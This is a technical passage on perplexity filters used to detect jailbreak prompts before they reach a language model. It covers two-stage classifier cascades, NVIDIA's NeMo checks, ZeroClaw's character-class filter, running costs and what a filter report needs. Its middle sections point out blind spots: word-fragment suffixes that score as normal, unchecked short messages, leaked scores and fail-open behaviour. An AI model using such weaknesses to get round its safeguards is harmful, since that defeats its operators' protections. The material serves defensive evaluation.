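Some systems send only uncertain cases to the second stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses two thresholds, and a slower language model decides the cases that score between them. A wider band takes more compute but, as *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) notes, misses fewer attacks. Using two thresholds suits a classifier whose middle scores reflect doubt about whether a prompt is harmful. Low perplexity doesn't measure whether a prompt is harmless, so an operator shouldn't treat it as a reason to skip the other checks.

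*CT0* (2026) tested a system with such a band on 2,210 requests, and the slower classifier ran on about a third of them. The system caught 94.4% of the harmful requests with a precision of 98.4%, but it flagged 14.8% of the harmless ones. About nine in ten test requests were harmful. If only one in 1,000 were, the precision would be 0.6%.

Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) runs a trained classifier on all traffic. The system sends flagged exchanges to a second classifier instead of refusing them, so the first stage can tolerate more false alarms. The second classifier receives about 10% of traffic and uses roughly three times as much compute per exchange as the first. Together they use about 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic. A perplexity filter could send additional prompts to the second classifier in such a system without removing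 any that the first classifier flagged.

### NVIDIA's perplexity checks

The two perplexity checks in NeMo Guardrails block flagged prompts by default. In NVIDIA's tutorial *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, a flagged prompt gets a fixed one-line refusal and never reaches a language model. The tutorial presents the checks as a cheaper and faster alternative to asking a language model whether each input is safe.

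The check on the beginning and end of a prompt flagged 0.04% of harmless prompts in NVIDIA's data. An operator whose traffic is mostly English prose could reasonably block the prompts it flags, after confirming the rate on local traffic. The check that divides length by perplexity flagged 7.44% of harmless prompts and caught 31% of jailbreaks. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, blocking every prompt this check flags would stop about 240 harmless prompts for each jailbreak, so its alarms should go to a second check instead.

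The library also "fails open". If the detector crashes, times out or returns an error, the library logs the failure but lets the prompt through without returning an error to the caller. This keeps the chatbot running during an outage, but without the detector's protection. NVIDIA advises operators to monitor the detector and to combine it with checks that don't depend on an outside service.

### ZeroClaw's character filter

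ZeroClaw's *Perplexity Filter (Opt-In)* (2026) describes a much simpler filter, which needs no language model. ZeroClaw is software for running an AI agent that people can message through apps such as Telegram. The filter is off by default "for compatibility and latency predictability", so existing installations behave as before and the check doesn't delay messages unless the operator turns it on. The documentation advises leaving it off unless the operator needs it.

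The code in ZeroClaw's *feat(security): add opt-in perplexity adversarial suffix filter* computes a score that has little to do with language. It sorts characters into six classes: lowercase letters, uppercase letters, digits, spaces, punctuation and everything else. It counts how often each class follows each other class in the message, leaving out the last 64 characters. It then computes the perplexity of those 64 characters in the same way as the bigram filter, but with classes instead of tokens. If one class followed another c times out of n, that step has a probability of (c + 1)/(n + 6). Replacing every lowercase letter with a random lowercase letter would leave the score unchanged, so a suffix made of word fragments can get a normal score.

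The default threshold is 18. With no earlier text to count, every step has a probability of 1/6 and the perplexity is 6, so a higher score requires steps that the earlier text made improbable. Suppose that text contains n steps from a lowercase letter, none of them to punctuation, and no punctuation at all. A step from a letter to punctuation then has a probability of 1/(n + 6), and a step back has a probability of 1/6. If the last 64 characters strictly alternate between the two, the perplexity is

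$$\sqrt{6(n+6)}$$

This reaches 18 when n is 48, so a message of ordinary length can exceed the threshold. But few attacks alternate so strictly. If a message has 200 earlier steps from lowercase letters and 13 isolated punctuation marks among its last 64 characters, its perplexity is only about 5. Thirteen marks are just enough to meet the filter's separate minimum for punctuation. Sixty-four punctuation marks in a row give a perplexity of about 6.

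In practice, most alarms probably come from another rule, which blocks a message, whatever its perplexity, if the last 64 characters contain a string of at least seven characters with a letter, a digit and two punctuation marks. In the program's own test of a suspicious suffix at the default settings, this rule raises the alarm, and the perplexity is about 2.7. Many version numbers, timestamps, file names and e-mail addresses would also trigger the rule. The documentation suggests raising the punctuation threshold to reduce false alarms on technical strings, but that threshold doesn't affect this rule.

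The filter's stated minimum message length is 32 characters, but with the default window it never checks messages under 72, because it needs at least eight characters before the window. When it blocks a message, it sends back the score and the threshold, which helps an owner adjust the settings but also shows an attacker how far the message is from the limit. ZeroClaw's *The security model*, a later overview, lists the program's other protections but not this filter, so newer versions may have dropped it.

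### Running costs

The table compares the resources needed to screen ten million requests a day. The processor counts are rough estimates that assume each processor handles one request at a time.

| Check | Reported time per request | Cost at ten million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Character statistics, ZeroClaw | Test limit of 50 ms | Under 6 processor cores |
| Trained first-stage classifier, *CT0* | 8 ms | About 1 processor |
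| GPT-2 Large on a GPU, NVIDIA | 115 ms | 13 GPUs |
| GPT-2 Large on a CPU, NVIDIA | 2,057 ms | 238 CPUs |
| Jev, *Escalate or Close* | Not compared | $93,000 a year |
| Clef, a costlier model, *Escalate or Close* | Not compared | $614,000 a year |

The tests used different hardware and lengths of text, so only large differences are meaningful. Even a small scoring model can be expensive. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, 13 GPUs would cost about $114,000 a year, more than Jev. Batching requests would lower that considerably, and so would shorter prompts, since NVIDIA's average includes some prompts of about 2,000 tokens. An operator who can read the protected model's own token probabilities avoids most of the cost.

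A filter can save money by reducing calls to an expensive check. In the two-stage example, running Clef only on the 6.4% of requests that are flagged would cost about $39,000 a year plus the cost of the filter, instead of $614,000. The saving is worthwhile only if the operator can accept missing the attacks that the filter doesn't flag.

### What to report about a filter

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares combinations of defenses by attack success, the quality of ordinary answers and added delay. A report on a perplexity filter needs those results and enough detail for someone else to reproduce them:

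- The scoring model and its version, any text placed before the prompt, the window length, the threshold and the data used to set it.
- The false positive rate for each language and kind of text, with the number of harmless prompts tested.
- The precision at a realistic share of attacks.
- The attack success rate with and without the filter, for plain requests, for attacks that ignore the filter and for adaptive attacks with a stated budget.
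- The response to an alarm, and the error rates of any second check on prompts already flagged.
- The delay and cost on named hardware, and what happens to prompts when the filter is unavailable.
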